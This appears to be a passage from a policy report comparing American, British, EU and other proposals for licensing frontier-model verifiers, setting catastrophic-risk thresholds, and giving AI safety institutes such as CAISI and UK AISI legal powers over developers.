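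King admires the bill but wants the Under Secretary to be able to raise or lower the compute threshold. He would also add a capability threshold, so that a model could qualify through high scores on official benchmarks. He points to another gap in the top tier, which requires both high revenue and high spending. A research company could spend well over $10 billion before selling anything and never need a verifier.

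### Who decides what is adequate

The bill's central standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A company meets it if its safeguards are enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. On the simplest reading, this cost-benefit test could permit far more risk than regulators of other industries do.

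A company that sold only AI and just qualified as very large would have revenue of about $1.7 billion a year. If customers get at least what they pay for, its models' benefits are worth at least that much. American agencies value preventing a death at very roughly $10 million, so an attack that kills 1,000 people would count as a loss of $10 billion. The benefits would outweigh the risk if the chance of such an attack were below 17% a year. The loosest limit that Anderson-Samways and colleagues found for accidents of that size is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 1,700 times stricter.

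A sensible auditor would not accept a 17% chance of mass murder. An auditor could count only the benefits a model adds beyond those of models already on sale, which might be a small fraction of the total. It could also treat deaths in a catastrophe as worse than the same number of road deaths. The bill permits both choices but doesn't require them. The test also doesn't depend on who gets the benefits, so gains to a company's customers can offset risks to people who have never used its models.

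Developers would make the first judgement about adequacy. A large developer must identify in its framework the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and must comply with that framework or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. This would give legal force to the kind of promises that companies made voluntarily in Seoul, but it would also reward companies for promising little, since a vague threshold is hard to breach. A company could also change an inconvenient threshold if it published a justification within 30 days.

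The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for these frameworks, which must address how developers identify their thresholds. It is unclear whether the Under Secretary could use these requirements to set the thresholds. The sponsors probably don't intend this, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow".

For very large developers, a licensed private auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, makes the next judgement. The auditor has access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. If it finds a weakness, it recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the auditor then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.

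An adverse opinion would be embarrassing, but the company could often carry on. It faces penalties if it doesn't hire a verifier, denies it access or fails to file its reports, but not merely because the verifier finds its safeguards inadequate. The Under Secretary's rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory, so they could give the verifier's opinions more force or leave them close to advice, depending on how far the Under Secretary wants to go. The company doesn't need the verifier's approval before it releases a model, so the verifiers would be certifying companies' safety practices more than their models.

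### Licensing the verifiers

The Under Secretary comes closest to being a full certifier, because nobody may work as a verifier without a licence. An applicant must submit a plan setting out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use. Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation in the models the applicant assesses.

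The Under Secretary would in effect set the threshold by deciding which applicants to license. In the earlier example of a biological attack in five stages, one applicant might propose to fail any company whose model lets novices pass each stage more than 14% of the time. Another might propose 40%. If success at one stage doesn't affect success at the next, the first plan allows a 5 in 100,000 chance of completing the attack and the second allows about 1 in 100. If the Under Secretary licensed both applicants, developers could choose between two plans, one of which allows about 190 times the risk of the other. Refusing the second applicant would mean deciding that 1 in 100 is too high, and the only guidance Congress has provided for that decision is to compare risks with benefits.

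The Under Secretary could take advice from expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, and would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods had become obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a licence if models the verifier had assessed failed to reach acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier had identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction and been ignored. This second rule gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but it is hard to apply before something goes wrong, because until then the only evidence that a verifier passed a dangerous model would be somebody else's estimate of the risk.

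The Under Secretary could also prevent the system from starting. Very large developers have to hire a verifier within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organisation with the capacity to take on the work. If the Under Secretary never licensed one, through caution, lack of staff or lack of interest, the duty would never apply. The bill requires licensing rules within 180 days but sets no deadline for the first licence.

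### Emergency orders

Only the commerce secretary could stop a model outright. The secretary could suspend or restrict its development, its release or the developer's own use of it after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new finding based on the facts at the time. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

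A verifier that found inadequate safeguards and an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary, a politician, would have to consult the Under Secretary before making the final decision, but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. If the secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a final order needs a technical assessment that applies them, but nothing requires the secretary to publish any, so the secretary might decide without a technical finding.

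Verifiers weigh a model's risks against its benefits, but the emergency test does not. It depends on an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", with no mention of benefits. On a literal reading, the secretary could suspend a model that a verifier had rightly passed because its benefits outweighed a real risk of killing 51 people. The word "present" may also extend the definition well beyond what most people would call imminent, since a risk can exist today even if the attack would take years to prepare.

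The courts would put some limits on this discretion. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges would check that the secretary had considered the evidence and given reasons, but they would be unlikely to substitute their own view of how much risk is too much.

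The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This matters because ARI claims that the Trump administration already prevents releases on unspecified criteria. If that is right, the government has a threshold that nobody outside can see. Under the bill, the secretary would have to explain each final order in writing, send it to Congress and publish it with any necessary redactions, so after a few orders outsiders could start to work out where the threshold lay.

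### What is left for CAISI

CAISI had a much larger role in the bill's predecessor, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft on 4 June. The draft would have established CAISI in law and put its director in charge of licensing and disciplining verifiers. The centre would also have received audit reports and referred cases to the attorney general. The draft had the same cost-benefit standard, so CAISI would have had to decide what that standard meant in practice when it approved or rejected verifiers' plans.

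The draft would also have let the commerce secretary, after consulting CAISI's director, make regulations that included "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. These regulations could have set binding risk or capability thresholds. The power would have expired after three years. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent clause, which is another reason to doubt that the Under Secretary could prescribe thresholds.

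The draft would have barred governments from regulating a company's related activities with information the company gave CAISI under the centre's listed duties. This would have protected voluntary testing, because companies could have shown CAISI their models without giving evidence against themselves. But it would also have made CAISI's double role awkward, because overseeing the verifiers was one of the listed duties, and a company might have argued that its own audit responses were protected too.

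The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI at all. Almost everything the June draft gave to its director goes to the Under Secretary. CAISI could still contribute, since developers' frameworks must explain how they incorporate widely accepted national approaches to reducing risk, and the rules for assessments have to take account of best practices. CAISI could also develop the methods that the secretary may publish for emergency findings. But nobody would have to ask for its help. Its remaining role would be voluntary testing and advice, as now, with another office making the decisions. (A separate text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in law.)

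King defends this division of labour, arguing that the country can benefit from CAISI's expertise without putting it in charge. The centre could supply testing methods that government and industry both respect, while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. He wants Congress to invest heavily in the centre's technical capacity.

The FRONTIER Act's weakness is the office that replaces CAISI. The bill creates the Under Secretary in one line of its definitions section and authorises no money for the office. It lets the Under Secretary charge developers only for the cost of registering them. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years, let the commerce secretary pay technical experts well above normal government salaries, and let CAISI charge fees to cover its costs.

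A new office with no dedicated budget would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model count as substantial. It would then have to judge whether each applicant's methods could detect a dangerous model, which requires the kind of specialists CAISI was meant to recruit. The Under Secretary would decide what Congress's undefined standard means, but Congress would have no say in the appointment. The commerce secretary would choose the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, although the president appoints and the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries.

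Congress could fix these faults by funding the office, requiring confirmation, and instructing the Under Secretary to get CAISI's assessment of a verifier's methods before granting a licence. Requiring that assessment would give CAISI a clear technical job and leave the licensing decision with the Under Secretary.

### The case for private verifiers

King prefers private verifiers to technical standards in law partly because verifiers can update their methods without a new statute. He also expects a market for verification to attract people who might not join the government, such as former engineers from AI companies, insurance specialists and staff from the world's AI safety institutes. Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted licensed verification organisations in state legislatures, similarly argues that government should set the goals and independent experts should work out how to check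 whether they are met.

The idea goes back at least to April 2023, when Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets objectives and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them. The scheme works best when the objective is specific. If a government set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on a certain kind of attack, verifiers could compete to find the most accurate and cheapest way to check compliance. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would also compete over how to interpret the objective.

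Developers choose their own verifier. King argues that they will avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or overpriced, so competition should improve the service. They might also avoid strict ones. King relies on the threat of verifiers losing their licences to prevent this. The threat would need to be credible, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone was killed or seriously injured and the plaintiff can prove wilful misconduct. The bill does ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to report each year on the verifiers' independence.

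Some AI safety advocates support the auditing provisions. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, called them "strong" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had thought the June draft would do more harm than good but called its successor "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Americans for Responsible Innovation also considers the bill an improvement but wants critical changes. It objects to the limits on state law and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Whistleblower reports matter for certification because a verifier may never ask for a test result it doesn't know is missing, while an employee of the company might know about the omission.

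### The case for government review

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks private verifiers can't replace the government. At an event on 17 November 2026, he argued that outside testers can help developers assess their models but lack the capacity and security clearances for a national-security review, according to MeriTalk. He also thinks such reviews should be mandatory.

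The point about clearances is stronger than the one about capacity. To judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen is dangerous, a tester may need to know which steps have defeated real weapons programmes, and governments keep that secret. The UK government gave a similar reason for creating its institute. Congress could arrange clearances for some verifiers' staff, but intelligence agencies would still control what they saw. A private verifier can add capacity by hiring more people if developers pay for them, often faster than a government agency can.

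Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, the Department of Commerce would write the regulations in coordination with the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also hand over information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

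The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. After that, the developer could generally release the model only if it implemented the NSA's recommendations. This is much closer to certification than anything a verifier does under the FRONTIER Act, because release depends on the result. However, the certifier would be an intelligence agency, and CAISI has no part in the process MeriTalk describes.

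Each set of recommendations would contain a threshold. If the NSA told one developer to block certain questions about viruses but let another answer them, it would be deciding what help is acceptable. The agency would probably classify much of its reasoning, so outsiders would have trouble comparing its decisions as the example of the four models requires.

The developer could also release its model if the government failed to complete the review in time. This protects companies from endless delay, but it makes the effective threshold depend on staffing. If several companies submitted models in the same month and the NSA could review only some of them, the companies could release the others whatever their capabilities. The FRONTIER Act has a comparable default, since nobody has to hire a verifier until the Under Secretary has licensed one.

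A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would give the job of testing models to the Department of Energy. Developers could not release models above the bill's compute threshold without taking part in the department's testing programme, but those that took part could release their models even if the results were alarming. The findings would inform a plan for permanent federal oversight, which Congress would then consider. The bill therefore postpones the choice of a risk threshold until there is more evidence, which is reasonable if no disaster happens in the meantime.

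Current federal policy is weaker than any of these bills. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Access is voluntary, and the order explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. If government testers find something alarming in those 30 days, they can tell the developer, but the order gives them no power to prevent a release.

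### Certification by treaty

The proposal that would give national institutes the most power comes from outside government. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten recommend a treaty that would require developers above a compute threshold to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

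The compute threshold would only determine who gets audited. Unless the treaty defined "unacceptable", the institutes would have to agree on a definition, because developers would have a reason to move to the country with the loosest limit if each institute applied its own. A common limit would be as hard to negotiate as the shared thresholds that Fort wants from the Seoul signatories. Governments could set the limit in the treaty and leave the institutes to apply it, which would make the treaty harder to negotiate but the institutes' job much easier to defend.

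The existing network has so far worked only on test methods and is far from this role. If the United States refused to join, as seems likely, the treaty would also not cover most of the models it was written for.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides | Standard | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Verifier on adequacy, commerce secretary on suspension | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; for suspension, an imminent catastrophic risk | Recommended corrections; suspension in an emergency |
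| June 2026 discussion draft | Private verifiers licensed by CAISI | Verifier on adequacy | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Recommended corrections; referral to the attorney general for violations |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or certain weapons | No release, in general, until the developer implements the NSA's recommendations |
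| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Developer, once it has taken part | None for passing | None for a bad result; no release for a developer that refuses to take part |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Developer | None that binds the developer | Nothing compulsory |
| Treaty proposal | Auditors overseen by a network of institutes | The network | "Unacceptable" risk | A pause in development |

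Of the American proposals, only the June draft would have had CAISI license or certify anyone, and its sponsors have abandoned that part. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft also met opposition for other reasons. Civil society groups attacked its limits on state law, and the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Gottheimer is a founding co-chair of that commission, so his own bill is a rival to the draft.

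None of the bills had become law by December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in July the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the June draft's other provisions, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill could be ready for a floor vote in December. The American AI Security Act is with the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

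By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The new version would override state laws only where they are less strict than the federal law, so a state could insist on a stricter test of adequacy than the federal verifiers use. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. None of the reported changes would specify a numerical likelihood or bring CAISI back.

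In November, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of a second House plan, the SAFE AI Act. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Trahan would then have a Democratic majority in both chambers and could decide whether the people who license verifiers should also have the power to set how much risk verifiers accept.

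## What legal powers the institutes have

Most of the American bills would create new powers because the existing institutes have very few. UK AISI and CAISI both test unreleased models from the largest developers, but neither can stop a model from going on sale or make a company hand one over. The EU AI Office is in a stronger position because it is part of the European Commission, which can now do both.

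### UK AISI

Ministers set up UK AISI inside a government department in 2023 without an Act of Parliament, and they could close it or change its job in the same way. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to Parliament by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Legally, these specialists work for a minister and have no powers of their own. They can test models because developers have agreed to let them.

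That agreement proved fragile in autumn 2026. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from access to frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. British ministers raised the matter with the developers and the American government, at a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland and again at the United Nations in New York. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that they had been working "to retain access" and that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The magazine reported that testing had resumed, which suggests that the institute had lost access for a time.

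A British law requiring access would have given the ministers more leverage, but it could not have overridden an American ban. A developer subject to both would probably have obeyed the ban and, if necessary, kept its model off the British market.

Ministers have promised such a law before. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the legislation never appeared and that there has been no progress under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham.

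In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The data protection regulator can act if a model misuses personal data, for example, but none of the 13 has the job of deciding whether a general-purpose model is too dangerous to release. A single regulator could have that job, and could then act on UK AISI's advice. Regulators warned the committee in February that legal powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation.

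The UK government prefers to rely on existing law. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that legal responsibilities are the same whether or not a technology uses AI, and that UK AISI "complements the regulatory regimes we have". The government has also rejected an emergency "kill switch", according to Mondaq.

Narayan's October statement, four weeks after the committee's report, did not propose an AI bill. Ministers are instead considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now in the House of Lords, so that organisations identify and report near misses involving AI. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that any reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential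 services, who would be the victims of an incident.

In a speech on the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan recalled that Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors in 1833 because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The inspectors had a statutory right to enter the mills, but there were far too few of them. UK AISI has a hundred experts but no statutory powers. Narayan told developers that "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he had no legal power to make them comply.

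A bill before Parliament from Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, would go much further. It would ban artificial superintelligence, which he defines as a system capable of causing serious damage to the UK's security. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors". The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November but lacks government support, and private members' bills rarely become law.

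### CAISI

CAISI also lacks a statute of its own. NIST (2024) traces the original institute to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The institute stayed open, but in June the Commerce Department changed its name and aims without a vote in Congress. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement.

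Congress has since appropriated money for the centre, which lets it operate but doesn't define its duties. A 2020 law directs NIST to work on voluntary AI standards, so the centre's work on standards has some indirect support in statute.

The functions listed on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's latest name, depend on consent. The centre makes "voluntary agreements" with developers and helps industry write "voluntary standards". It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", which could include a threshold set by the EU AI Office.

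The centre's national-security tests focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those from cyberattacks and chemical weapons. This focus is a reasonable use of a small staff, but it is hard to apply to risk thresholds, which mostly concern disasters that have never happened. An official who wanted to keep the centre out of work on thresholds could argue that a 1 in 10,000 chance of a biological attack is not demonstrable.

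Voluntary agreements can still give testers deep access. According to NIST (2026), developers frequently give the centre models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A company that shared a model only to avoid a court fine could be much less helpful, so a law compelling access would have to specify which version of the model testers get, for how long, and with what technical support. However, under the present voluntary agreements, a developer can withdraw when the results become inconvenient, which is when the tests matter most.

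### What Congress might give CAISI

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, would put CAISI into law. Representative Obernolte introduced it with four colleagues on 18 June 2026. It would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it inside NIST. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which replaced the original text, lists three general activities:

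- "Measure risks related to artificial intelligence systems", including risks to national and economic security
- "Support the exchange of information" between outside organisations and federal agencies, to help reduce those risks
- "Support activities to ensure continued leadership in the United States" in AI research, development and evaluation

The director's duties would include improving protection against the theft, tampering and misuse of models, and evaluating American systems and those of foreign adversaries. The director would also set up a process for voluntary testing agreements, covering cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The centre would support NIST's laboratories in the "development and voluntary adoption" of standards, and check whether companies were adopting them.

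The centre would measure risks, but the bill doesn't require anyone to decide how much risk the public should bear.

The closest thing to a threshold is the definition of a "covered" AI system, which the centre would have to help write within 180 days, in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence and other officials. The definition must identify the "characteristics and capabilities" of systems that matter for national or economic security. If it included any model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without help, it would closely resemble a capability threshold. But meeting the definition would only make a model eligible for a voluntary test, so in practice it would work more like a compute threshold.

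The director could also take any other action needed for the centre's general activities. This would probably let the director publish a recommended capability threshold as a best practice. Developers could ignore it, because the bill gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

The bill is more useful to an adviser. It would guarantee the director a place in any interagency White House process on AI policy and let the director send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. But nobody would have to reply, and the director could choose whether to publish the centre's evaluations. A president could therefore reject a clear warning about a model without the public finding out.

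A confidentiality clause like the one in the June discussion draft would also stop regulators from acting on information that developers gave the centre. If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, officials enforcing the FRONTIER Act might have to ignore what the centre had learned under this bill. It is unclear whether the centre's own test scores would count as information the developer provided.

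The bill also allows, but does not require, the commerce secretary to study whether the centre should leave NIST, either by moving to another agency of the Commerce Department or by becoming a separate agency within it. The study would examine the advantages and disadvantages of these options and make recommendations on funding and any additional authority. The secretary would have to send it to Congress within 30 days of finishing. Congress would have to pass another law to give the centre any new powers the study recommended. The centre's legal basis would expire five years after the bill's enactment.

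The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) dates the vote to 25 June and reports that members put off deciding how much money to authorise. The committee also adopted at least two further amendments by voice vote, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, so the version it sent to the House differs somewhat from the substitute. Saxena found the bill still waiting for a floor vote in mid-September.

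The Future of AI Innovation Act, which Cantwell and three other senators introduced in February 2026, would also give CAISI a basis in law. According to MeriTalk, NIST would develop teams to attack and defend AI systems, cybersecurity toolkits, and standards for detecting and watermarking synthetic content. The bill would also require safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats, and an alliance with friendly countries on standards.

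The bill's safeguards would be voluntary standards. None of the provisions MeriTalk describes would have CAISI decide how much risk is acceptable. The sponsors want a review of federal regulations that may be holding AI back. An earlier version cleared the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote in 2024 but never became law. Like H.R. 9363, the new version will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

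Other proposals could return in the new Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's plan for NIST to lead a process for testing and verifying models, which could bring CAISI closer to certifying them. Representative Ted Lieu's plan would let the homeland security secretary order the shutdown of AI systems that cause certain catastrophic incidents. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would give the power to stop a model to a cabinet member, who is more accountable to the public than a laboratory director.

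### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office's powers formally belong to the European Commission. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can first require a developer to supply documents and information. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For the evaluation, it can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can then tell the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

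The Act calls these instructions "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that refuses access for an evaluation. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

These powers fall short of certification. A developer must notify the Commission when a model passes the compute threshold, but doesn't need approval to release it. A dangerous model could therefore be on sale for some time before the Commission restricted it. If the developer had released the model's weights for anyone to download, a recall couldn't retrieve the copies already downloaded.

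The Act also sets no numerical risk threshold for intervention. The Commission can demand safeguards if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. Officials will have to interpret that phrase, and the obvious place to start is the tiers that developers write for themselves under the EU's code of practice.

The Commission can amend the compute threshold without a new Act, although the European Parliament and the member states can object. The Act gives the Commission no express power to set a general risk threshold. If the Commission had found the code of practice inadequate, it could have written common rules on how developers assess and reduce systemic risk, and those rules might have included a general risk threshold. It judged the code adequate in August 2025.

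### South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Canada

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. It is unusual in having a basis in statute. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister operate an AI safety institute. The act also requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce the models' risks and submit the results to the minister, who can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. The institute itself has none of these powers. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a small sum for a frontier developer.

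Japan placed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate problems and offer guidance, but includes no penalties. Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute. Canada launched its institute, which shares the acronym CAISI with the US institute, inside the federal innovation department in November 2024. Two months later, a bill to regulate high-impact AI systems died when Parliament was prorogued. The Singaporean and Canadian institutes began as research programmes without regulatory powers.

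### What each body could do today

| Body | Legal basis | Can it compel access? | Can it set binding rules? | Can it block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Ministerial decision | No | No | No |
| CAISI | Executive decision, with money from Congress | No | No | No |
| CAISI under H.R. 9363 | Statute, for five years | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | EU AI Act | Yes, through the Commission | In part, through the Commission | Yes, through the Commission, in the EU market |
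| South Korea's institute | Statute lets the science minister run it | No, but the minister can investigate | No | No, but the minister can order violations to stop |
| Japan's institute | Government decision | No | No | No |
| Singapore's institute | Government designation of a university centre | No | No | No |
| Canada's institute | Government programme | No | No | No |

All of these bodies can already advise on thresholds. In Britain, no minister has a general power to stop a model because it is too risky, so a minister who accepted UK AISI's recommended limit could only pass it on to the developers. South Korea's institute can advise a minister who at least receives developers' risk assessments. The EU AI Office can advise the Commission, but since it is part of the Commission, the same officials may both estimate a risk and decide whether it is acceptable.

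The institutes could also draft voluntary thresholds now. CAISI has the most obvious mandate because it works on standards. UK AISI could draft them too, since Narayan wants it to take "a significant role" in shaping an international understanding of technical standards. A binding threshold would require an Act of Parliament in Britain and an Act of Congress in the United States, and H.R. 9363 would not be enough.

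Only the EU AI Office comes close to having the power to certify models. The British and American governments could achieve part of the same effect through procurement, probably without new legislation. A department could refuse to buy any model that its national institute had not tested and found to be below a published capability threshold. UK AISI would have to drop its policy of not designating systems as safe, but ministers made that policy and could change it. A developer that failed the test would lose government contracts but could still sell the model to other customers.

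Stronger powers would need a British law that requires developers to provide access before release and lets someone restrict a model. The law would also have to set a risk threshold or name who chooses it. Parliament could give both decisions to a minister or a new regulator and leave the testing to the institute. Even then, the law would do little about models that developers abroad release for anyone to download. Narayan acknowledged in his speech that such models make it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island".

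## How independent the institutes are of governments and developers

An institute without legal powers has to stay on good terms with political leaders, who choose its director and control its budget, and with developers, who decide whether it gets access to their models. Both groups care about its results. An institute is independent enough to help set thresholds if its risk estimates would be the same whatever results those groups preferred. It doesn't need the same independence on how much risk to accept, which is a choice for elected politicians.

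### How a government can bend a threshold

A government that wants a lenient threshold can change an assumption behind it without changing the official risk limit. In the earlier example of a biological attack in five stages, an estimate of 0.2 attempted attacks a year produced a capability threshold of about 14% per stage. If a compliant director accepted an estimate of 0.02, the threshold would rise to about 22%. A developer could then release a model that helps novices pass each stage 20% of the time. On the original estimate, that model would pose more than six times the risk allotted to the developer. Outsiders would struggle to object, because the estimate relies partly on secret intelligence.

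Governments can also act more crudely by replacing an institute's director, keeping its results secret or ignoring them. All three appear to have happened to CAISI in 2026, though some examples are better documented than others.

In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre. The White House removed him four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the two were in dispute at the time.

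A Commerce Department official gave Mitchell (2026) a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, saying the department was grateful to Burns but had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell's sources said the department picked Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join. The accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had started, but in both the administration chose a director and changed its mind almost immediately.

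The evidence on the testing agreements is thinner. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced agreements in early May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Transformer, the department removed the description of the agreements from its website that same month without explanation. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary to justify the removal. His letter cites press reports, including Transformer's, so it doesn't independently confirm the removal. The testing seems to have continued.

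More sources support the claim that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews, reportedly because the administration was still implementing Trump's June executive order on AI. A short pause would make sense, because the order gives joint responsibility for a classified testing process to three other agencies, which the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, identifies as the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. But five months later, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* still reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

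The pause had exceptions. In October, the centre helped publish the practices for AI incidents described earlier. In July, it and UK AISI released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna quotes their finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. It would be worrying if the centre could publicise the faults of Chinese models but not American ones, since a threshold that applies only to foreign competitors is closer to trade policy. However, one report is weak evidence of such a pattern, and Khanna mainly complains that CAISI no longer publishes findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

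In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer concludes that the centre's tests had little influence on the decision and that it came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Fall had reportedly been briefed on the models' capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested one of them days before it went offline. However, Transformer cites a Politico list of the officials who took part in the first discussions of Mythos, none of whom worked for CAISI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

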